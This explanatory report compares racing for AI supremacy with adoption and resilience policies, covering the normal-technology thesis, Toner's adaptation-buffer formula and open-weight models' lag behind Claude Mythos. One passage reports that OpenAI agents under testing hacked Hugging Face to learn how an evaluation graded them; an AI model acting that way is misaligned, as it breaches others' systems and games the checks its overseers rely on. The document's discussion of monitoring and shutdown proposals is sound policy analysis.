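# Resilience and Adoption as Alternatives to Racing for AI Supremacy

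## The race for AI supremacy and the alternative its critics propose

A common view in Washington is that the chief aim of national policy on artificial intelligence (AI) should be to reach the most capable AI before any rival does. Pursuing that aim is called racing. A smaller group of researchers argues that a country gains more from using AI widely and well, and from coping when AI fails or someone misuses it. They propose adoption and resilience instead. Adoption means that people, firms and public bodies put AI to actual use. Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source.

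Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Many developers keep these on their own servers and sell access. With an open-weight model, by contrast, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves).

### What it means to race

American politicians of both parties describe AI as a race with China. The Republican senator Ted Cruz wants the United States to win it by innovating faster and not imposing European-style rules on developers. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind on AI will fall behind in every other field. Industry lobbyists used the same reasoning to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Contributors to Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, gathered these statements to criticise the idea of a race that America must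 win at all costs.

The case for racing rests on three ideas that, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, took hold in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. The case depends most on the last idea, because without it a lead of a few months would matter little.

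*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains how a small lead in AI might become a large one. If a developer ran 10,000 copies of an AI system that could do world-class AI research at a hundred times human pace, even a tenfold overall speedup over today's research would fit a decade of progress into a year. Rivals might then never catch up. The end point could be superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

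Their strategy for this prospect has three elements, the first of which is deterrence. They expect any state that sees a rival close to a monopoly on superintelligence to sabotage the rival's project, and they think fear of sabotage will hold everyone back, much as fear of retaliation did with nuclear weapons. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage would escalate from spying on developers to covertly spoiling the training of a model, then to open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally to physical strikes on data centres.

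Competitiveness, the second element, involves building national strength. States would make advanced chips at home so that a crisis over Taiwan could not cut off their supply, and they would ease immigration for foreign AI scientists. They would also bring AI into their armed forces and write legal rules for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf.

The third is nonproliferation, which covers policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep powerful AI from terrorists and small pariah states. They would track advanced chips as governments track enriched uranium, protect the parameters of the strongest models from theft, and have AI companies block malicious users.

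The three reject a crash program, meaning a concentrated state-led effort to build the most advanced AI quickly, such as the new Manhattan Project that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has suggested. But like those who want to race, they expect that sole possession of superintelligence could let one state dominate all the others, and this is the first point their critics dispute. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, doubts that there will be a moment when one state alone has it. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. He also doubts the threat behind MAIM, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have an obvious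 threshold for when to strike.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "race". Analysts at RAND have identified five races: to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI, to adopt AI at scale in the economy, to dominate the global AI market, and to manage large-scale risk. A racing policy puts developing AGI ahead of the other four. The critics care most about economic adoption and managing large-scale risk.

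### AI as normal technology

The critics took their main theory from *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, in that it is powerful and useful for almost everything, but its effects depend on how fast people and organisations change. They contrast this with the view of AI as a separate species that will determine its own future.

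Some readers took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had never meant either. They pointed out that few observers foresaw the harm that flattering chatbots would do to some users, while the widely predicted wave of AI manipulation in elections had not arrived. Such surprises are one of their reasons for wanting institutions that can adapt.

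The thesis distinguishes invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which people tend to confuse. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require changes to firms, habits and laws. Different constraints limit how fast each can happen. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human, because it could practise against itself at no risk. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, with better cars gathering better data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads injure people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades too, even if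 the methods improve very fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have far more power because of their knowledge and tools. On this account, a more capable AI system endangers human control only if it first acquires power and then uses it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step can't be stopped, and they concentrate on preventing the second through alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as humans intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep systems from acquiring that much power, through measures such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs.

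The same reasoning implies that, for countries, using AI matters more than possessing it. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that countries differ greatly in how well they spread new technology through their economies, and that this difference strongly affects their power.

In the later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce their thesis to the causal claim that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so society has many chances to shape them. They concede that many readers find this almost tautological, and they hold that it would remain true even if AI systems could improve themselves. Their forecast of decades is bolder and easier to test, though they present it as a median outcome and give no probabilities. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in any reply to people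 who want to race for military reasons.

Slow diffusion gives little protection against deliberate attack, because an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on how well society prepares. The alternative to racing therefore needs resilience as well as adoption.

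Nonproliferation and resilience policies would respond differently to a forged email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. A nonproliferation policy would restrict access to AI models that can write such emails. A resilience policy would improve mail filters, browsers and staff training, which help against forged emails whether a person or an AI wrote them. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, largely because they expect any restriction to hold for only a few months.

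### STABL and its chart

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL) with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani, announcing it in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want to make it central.

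They explain their position with a two-by-two chart of attitudes to AI. The vertical axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and the inertia of organisations.

The technological determinists, at the top left, expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who agree that capability determines everything and therefore want to slow it down. People at the bottom right treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. They understand the bottlenecks well, but in the STABL founders' view they can end up defending the status quo for its own sake, for example by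 resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. The bottom left would hold anyone who takes neither matter seriously. STABL places itself at the top right, where its founders think there are few people.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Someone at the bottom right replies that clinical trials take years no matter how fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reply and ask how to make trials faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulation or rethinking how regulators work.

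The founders drew this chart to introduce their own group, and it shows them in a favourable light. It also misplaces some people. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to upset the balance of power, which would put them at the top left, yet they count reorganising armed forces around AI and keeping society stable during automation among the hardest problems a state will face. The chart is more useful for showing that the critics of racing want to combine high expectations of the technology with close attention to the institutions that have to absorb it.

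### Other routes to similar policies

Several people support much the same policies without relying on the normal-technology thesis. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, but she disagrees about the remedy. She wants governments to build defences during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between learning that a dangerous capability is coming and that capability becoming widely available. She accepts limited delays in releasing new models if they lengthen that time. Her argument covers misuse by people, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

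Advocates of restraint in grand strategy, who want America to fight less abroad and rely on trade and diplomacy, start from national security. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen apply their ideas to AI in *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. On the restraint view, a Chinese lead matters only if it grows large enough to undermine American security, and China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat. The United States can therefore focus on its economy and use fewer trade restrictions as weapons. Lonergan and Jensen agree only partly with Narayanan and Kapoor, because they still want America to strive for global leadership in AI, with heavy domestic investment and light regulation. Mazarr is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor. He proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and he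 makes resilience central to his strategy, though he also wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, approaches resilience through technology policy. In *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang assume that dangerous capabilities will spread rapidly and argue that too few projects use AI to build things that help defenders more than attackers. They draw on differential technology development, the idea that society should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Their essay introduces IFP's *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of concrete projects. IFP has sought proposals for the collection since January 2026 and pays authors $10,000 for each one it publishes.

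### The parts of the agenda

No single group has signed up to the whole list, but taken together the proposals come to eight parts:

- Governments build state capacity, the ability to understand a problem, decide on a response and carry it out, partly by hiring people with technical expertise.
- Public policy helps AI spread through the economy, for example through training, open government data and clear rules on liability.
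- People who defend computer systems, including those of hospitals, schools and power grids, get strong AI tools and use them to find flaws before attackers do.
- Against biological attack, suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders while health authorities watch for outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment.
- Operators of essential services prepare to keep running under attack and to recover afterwards, and governments shore up institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press.
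- Developers release open-weight models, so that control of AI does not rest with a few companies and outsiders can study and adapt the technology.
- Companies report harmful incidents involving AI, and the law protects whistleblowers and independent researchers.
- Regulators who already oversee fields such as aviation and medicine supervise AI there, in place of one authority for all of AI.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect most resilience measures to help whatever course AI takes. The exceptions are open models and dividing authority among many regulators, which would add to resilience if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these two cautiously and be ready to change course.

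## The argument for resilience over restricting access

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject nonproliferation almost entirely. They argue that restrictions on access to powerful AI will fail, leaving any country that relied on them less safe.

### Why restrictions might fail

The argument for resilience starts with the number of people who already know how to build AI. Many organisations have published the code, data and training methods behind capable models. Cost does not stop the actors governments worry about most, because a state or a rich company can afford to train a state-of-the-art model. Restricting access would therefore need more international cooperation than governments have ever managed.

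Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but it took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this partial success to enriched uranium, a physical material that every bomb-maker needs and few can produce, and they see no equivalent in AI.

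Enforcement also has to become stricter over time. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training a model of a given ability, so inspectors would have to watch more and more data centres. Criminals would ignore licensing rules. To keep a capability out of reach, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, and then paid online access to models that companies run on their own servers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask where supporters of restriction would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or limit the movement of AI researchers between countries. They expect governments to want similar powers over the next digital technology with both good and dangerous uses.

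Finally, a single barrier can fail all at once. If someone steals a model's parameters, or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the restriction stops protecting anybody. Thezvi noted in *AI #165* that unauthorised users from an online forum gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos. Restriction also concentrates the market, and when many applications depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for much the same reason.

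Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to safeguards inside a model. An attacker can ask for a list of a company's employees, then for their public posts, then for a persuasive email. Each request looks harmless, and only the attacker knows how they fit together. A developer could give the model more information about its users, such as their search history, so that it could judge their intentions. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that giving AI systems more data and more independent judgement would make them more dangerous.

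### Four ways to govern a technology

Even if restrictions leak, resilience might not work any better. To explain why they choose resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on *Resilience* (2017), in which Marchant and Stevens, legal scholars at Arizona State University, compare four approaches to governing a new technology.

| Approach | What it involves | When it takes effect | Default | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
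| Risk analysis | Estimate the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level | Before harm | Permit | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Restrict the technology until someone shows it is safe | Before harm | Prohibit | Genetic modification of a flu virus |
| Liability | Make those who caused the harm pay for it | After harm | Prohibit | A self-driving car accident |
| Resilience | Watch for harm, limit it and recover | After harm | Permit | Artificial intelligence |

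Risk analysis works well for chemicals because laboratories can test them on cells and animals, but it works badly when nobody knows what to test for. Precaution tends to overlook the benefits people lose while a technology stays off the market. Liability requires the victim to prove who caused the harm. Marchant and Stevens imagine someone who develops lung disease after inhaling carbon nanotubes. Many companies make nanotubes, the disease may take decades to appear, and by then the company responsible may no longer exist.

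Narayanan and Kapoor choose resilience mainly because they think nobody can identify AI's risks reliably before people use it. They also reject attempts to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because forecasters have nothing comparable to a car insurer's accident records or a poker player's knowledge of what is in the deck. Forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more.

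Marchant and Stevens give only qualified support to choosing resilience over restricting access. They assigned AI to resilience in 2017 because they considered the risk of superintelligence "diffuse and distant", and they wrote that the case for precaution is much stronger when risks are serious and irreversible. A reader who expects superintelligence within a few years could accept their framework and still put AI in the same category as the flu virus. They also recommended combining the four approaches. According to a summary from ASU Law, Marchant's law school, resilience should not entirely replace risk analysis and precaution.

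Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience more broadly than Marchant and Stevens do. For Marchant and Stevens, both legal scholars, resilience begins once something has gone wrong. When a storm hits a power grid, for example, a resilient system limits how many homes lose power and reconnects them quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also include measures that stop a shock, such as the sudden spread of a dangerous capability, from causing harm. They would count screening orders for synthetic DNA as resilience, while Marchant and Stevens would probably call it prevention. The broader definition makes resilience a stronger alternative to restriction, but it also blurs the contrast between the two, since DNA screening restricts access too, though to materials and not to AI models.

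### Four categories of resilience policy

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four categories:

- Policies that strengthen society in general protect the foundations of democracy, including the free press and fair labour markets.
- Policies that lay the groundwork for technical defences include funding for research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
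- Direct defences include early-warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, incident reporting and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- Policies that spread control of AI include open models, more competition between developers, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators in place of one.

Spreading control is the only part of the argument for resilience that depends on AI remaining a normal technology. If it does, the main danger is people and organisations using AI for their own ends, and having many developers and regulators prevents any of them from gaining too much power. If someone builds a superintelligent AI that humans have to contain, every additional developer or copy is another place where containment can fail. Narayanan and Kapoor see no compromise between the two approaches, because containing a superintelligence requires centralising control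 and guarding against concentrated power requires spreading it.

Changing course later, as they advise, is hard with open models. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's parameters once it publishes them. A government could still stop future releases, but it could not recall models that were already public. The boundary between the categories is also thin, and a government could easily slide from encouraging defenders to use AI, which counts as safe under either forecast, to making AI widely available for defence, which does not.

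The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell in June 2026, thinks they rely too much on resilience. He would rather they confronted how AI adds to the power of a few already dominant companies. Competition and open models would partly meet his objection, but these are the policies Narayanan and Kapoor are most cautious about.

### Thompson's case for extraordinary measures

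The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts much of the normal-technology thesis. He notes that American economic growth is average, that unemployment is below 5 percent, and that employment and wages are rising even for radiologists, whose jobs once looked vulnerable to AI. But he asks what follows if the thesis is wrong. He argues that AI that writes its own code might begin to improve itself, unlike cars, which changed the world but did not transform themselves. He cites an estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a 60 percent chance that this will happen by 2028.

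Thompson also argues that AI has capabilities that surprise even its developers, so earlier technologies are a poor guide to its dangers. If AI is abnormal in this way, he thinks, governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their second essay in reply. They complain that Thompson leaves these extraordinary measures vague, and they offer three marks by which to recognise one:

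- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive policy could deal with the risk.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product criminals might misuse, or the public that loses access to the product.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

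A measure with just one of these marks can count as extraordinary, and the more marks it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Ohm similarly places the burden of proof on those who say that AI will be unlike any earlier technology.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is a mild example. It asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Companies can refuse, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no power to block a release. The order is somewhat precautionary but places only a light burden on developers. When such an order was still a rumour, Kapoor and Narayanan rated it low on their scale and thought it could give defenders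 time to prepare. The order fits the third mark better, because it came from the president alone. In September, the White House had still not published the testing framework it had finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not scrutinise it.

A ban on open-weight models under emergency powers would have all three marks. It would come before the harm it was meant to prevent, take useful models away from researchers and businesses, and avoid a vote in Congress. A ban passed by Congress would still have the first two. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could carry out such a ban. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. An American ban could therefore heavily burden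 law-abiding users at home while attackers abroad kept downloading the models.

In the summer of 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing broke into outside systems, which complicated the second mark. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress that the companies had not released these models to the public. No outside criminal was involved, so rules on how companies test their models would burden the people responsible for the harm. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and had relied too much on companies to take basic precautions. They now want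 the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe stronger Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

### The encryption precedent

Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's attempt to control encryption in the 1990s as a warning. Officials feared that software for scrambling messages would let criminals hide their communications from the police. The government restricted exports of the software and proposed that every product contain a back door for investigators. It also used a law on arms exports to open a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of the encryption algorithm RSA on a T-shirt. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions,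 and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

In another case from the same decade, lawmakers narrowed a restriction before passing it. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The final version covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime by providing instructions, so the burden fell on wrongdoers.

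The encryption case shows that a government can misjudge a technology whose main benefits have yet to appear, but it is weaker evidence about AI that can be used for attacks. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, while an AI model that finds flaws in software can help a thief as well as the software's owner. The encryption algorithm was also short enough to print on a shirt, whereas the largest AI models need specialised hardware. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves mention a contrasting case, in which the FBI expanded its surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite, and Americans accepted the increase in government power.

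### Surprise and self-improvement

The reply to Thompson is less convincing on surprise. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss surprises that arise from how people use a technology. Thompson worries about an earlier stage, when a developer discovers what a model can do only after building it. In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan partly conceded this point, admitting that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, because its abilities develop unevenly. They still recommend identifying specific risks and building defences against each.

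Nobody can build a specific defence against an ability that nobody has noticed. But a regulator deciding what to ban has the same problem, so Thompson's point supports testing models before release more clearly than it supports banning them.

Self-improvement is the more serious challenge. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against human intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further evidence might show the true risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and later measurements ruled out a collision. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend researching speculative risks before imposing drastic restrictions. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to giving such risks a lower priority. It forecasts that AI will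 enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and overturn most assumptions about what it cannot do. The two sides disagree about whether the evidence will arrive in time to act on it.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls the normal-technology premise deeply wrong but thinks its policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down AI would also slow defenders while their adversaries sped up.

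### Chips and the value of a few months

Kapoor and Narayanan overstate the case when they say AI has no physical bottleneck. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track chips as they track uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan accept American export controls on chips as a modest measure that can help a country keep its technical lead, but they doubt these controls keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, who can download an open-weight model or pay for access to a closed one.

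The comparison with uranium fails because AI models can be copied. Every bomb needs its own nuclear material, but once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains the parameters can copy them at almost no cost. Running the copies still takes hardware. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models need specialised machines, while others run on a personal device. Chip controls could therefore limit how many copies of a large model a hostile state can run at once, but they would do little to stop a criminal running a small model on a laptop. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

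Even a short delay can be useful. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. A software company might use those months to fix its products, while a hospital with old equipment might need years. Toner supports limited delays because their value depends on what defenders can do with them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who advised rejecting nonproliferation in 2025, have softened their position and agree that restricting access might help in the short run.

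They also argue that relying on restrictions distracts from better defences. But they say governments neglect resilience because the American state struggles to pass laws, fund programmes and coordinate agencies. Lifting restrictions would not fix that problem. If a government fails to build the defences, a restriction that lasts a few months may be the only protection its citizens have.

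## How much time society has before a dangerous capability spreads

Whether a few months' delay is worthwhile depends on how long a dangerous capability would take to spread without it and how long defenders need to prepare. Toner's adaptation buffer is a way to compare these two times.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner starts by noting that training the world's best model costs more each year, because each new leader takes more computing power. But once a developer has reached a certain level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which by one estimate took at least $4.6 million of computing to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations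 had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed.

Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model of similar skill released five months later. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28.

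A policy can therefore aim at a frontier target or a fixed-capability target. A frontier target is whichever models are the most advanced at the time. Few organisations can afford to build them, so a government can keep track of who does. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid or engineer smallpox. The number of people who can obtain that ability grows over time. According to Toner, an AI task that once took a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

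Misuse by terrorists requires only a fixed level of AI capability, so Toner expects permanent restrictions to fail against it. Some people reply that defenders will always have newer models than attackers. She thinks this advantage will help in some cases, but she treats it as one part of preparing, not a reason to rely on restriction.

### The buffer as a formula

Let F be the date when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, and W the date when it becomes widely available. The buffer is the time between them:

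B = W − F

A defence also has a lead time, L, which runs from the decision to build it until it works at scale. If work starts on date F, society is exposed for

max(0, L − B)

A defence that takes less time than the buffer leaves no exposed period if work starts immediately. If the defence takes L months, the buffer lasts B months and work starts d months late, the exposed period is max(0, L + d − B) months. A month's delay therefore has the same effect on the exposed period as a buffer one month shorter.

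The buffer's start and end dates are both inexact. The buffer can start before any model has the capability. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. Wide availability usually means that anyone can download a capable model, but some attackers will get access earlier by stealing or buying it, and others will lack the hardware to run it. The formula also counts a defence only once it is complete, although a half-finished programme of repairs protects whatever it has already repaired.

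### The case of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off the market (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic described it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) entirely on its own. If the buffer before that ability spread began in April, its length depended on how far behind other developers were.

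The Institute for Progress estimated that open and Chinese models were about eight months behind. That implied wide availability in December, which left about four months as of August. Other forecasts were close. An opinion piece in the Financial Times, *China's own Mythos is coming*, estimated that America had seven months, perhaps slightly more, to strengthen its entire digital infrastructure. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, according to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

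In July these forecasts looked safe, even pessimistic. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the cyberattack ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Three weeks later another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the model's parameters about two weeks later. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), concluded that attackers now had access to models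 comparable to Mythos Preview. If this is right, the buffer was a little under five months, and defenders who thought in August that they had four months left had a few weeks.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a rival's open one. The security firm Irregular found a larger gap. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models. The two findings are compatible because building one exploit is a different skill from carrying an attack through a whole network, and the first can become widely available before the second.

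By the end of the year the evidence was firmer. Moonshot published the parameters of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests on three new simulated networks with better security than the earlier ones. Kimi matched Mythos 5, which dates from June, so the lag was about five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as the April preview, an open model had caught up with the preview by November at the latest, seven months after its announcement, and the eight-month forecast was at least a month too long. It was about three months too long if GLM-5.3 counts as a match.

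### How large the lag usually is

Rivals took about as long to match Mythos as they had to match earlier models, even though Mythos was a large jump in ability. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months came from two kinds of test. On the first, a set of 70 short tasks ranging from work for a novice to work for an expert with ten years' experience, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, performed like closed models four months older. The second used simulated company networks, including one where an attacker must complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

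Other estimates are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the June model matched a closed model from February on hacking and one from the previous December overall. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability. Mozilla, which favours open models, calculated a lag of 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared general scores on 3 December and found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days.

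AISI thinks its July tests slightly underestimated the open models, because its staff did not tune them for the best performance. But its simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. The danger can also grow while the lag stays the same. AISI's December results suggest that the gap has broadly held since July, but open and closed models have both become more capable. When closed models improve faster, defenders have the same five months to prepare for a larger jump in what attackers can do.

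### A defence that takes six months and one that takes thirty-six

Suppose a software company needs 6 months to repair its products, and a country's hospitals need 36 months to replace their old equipment. The table applies the formula to both, using the different dates for Mythos-level hacking. All figures are in months.

| Start and end of the buffer | Time available | Exposed period, 6-month defence | Exposed period, 36-month defence |
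|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2026 (the eight-month forecast) | 8 | 0 | 28 |
| The same forecast, with work starting in August | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| April to the end of August 2026 (GLM-5.3) | 5 | 1 | 31 |
| April to November 2026 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 7 | 0 | 29 |
| April 2025 to the end of August 2026 (a year's warning before Mythos, then GLM-5.3) | 17 | 0 | 19 |

For the six-month defence, a month or two determines whether it is finished in time. A company that began in April either finished in time or came close, while one that waited until August was bound to be late. For the 36-month defence, it hardly matters whether open models are five or eight months behind, since the exposed period is more than two years either way. Such slow defences are common. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that many systems already go without available repairs for months or years.

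The last row shows the effect of an earlier warning. In a report on funding CAISI, IFP argues that there was over a year of warning that AI was approaching Mythos's level, yet the federal government was largely unprepared when Mythos arrived. If so, the buffer was long, but the government used little of it. How private defenders used the months after April is a separate question.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

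A country facing a two-year exposed period needs ways to limit the damage while the slow defences are still being built. Bernardi and colleagues provide a framework for finding such measures. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. They treat what the AI can do and who has it as fixed, and ask what else could change.

The path to harm can be divided into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or limiting who can use it, acts on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the last three.

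If a terrorist group plans to use AI to attack a power grid, governments can help to avoid the attack by making it harder or riskier, for example by detecting intruders early and agreeing with other countries to prosecute them. Grid operators defend against it by repairing flaws, so that an attack doesn't cut off the power. If the power goes out anyway, backup generators in hospitals, rehearsed plans for restarting the grid and compensation for victims remedy some of the damage. These measures can take very different amounts of time to put in place. A hospital can probably buy a generator long before it can replace its computer systems.

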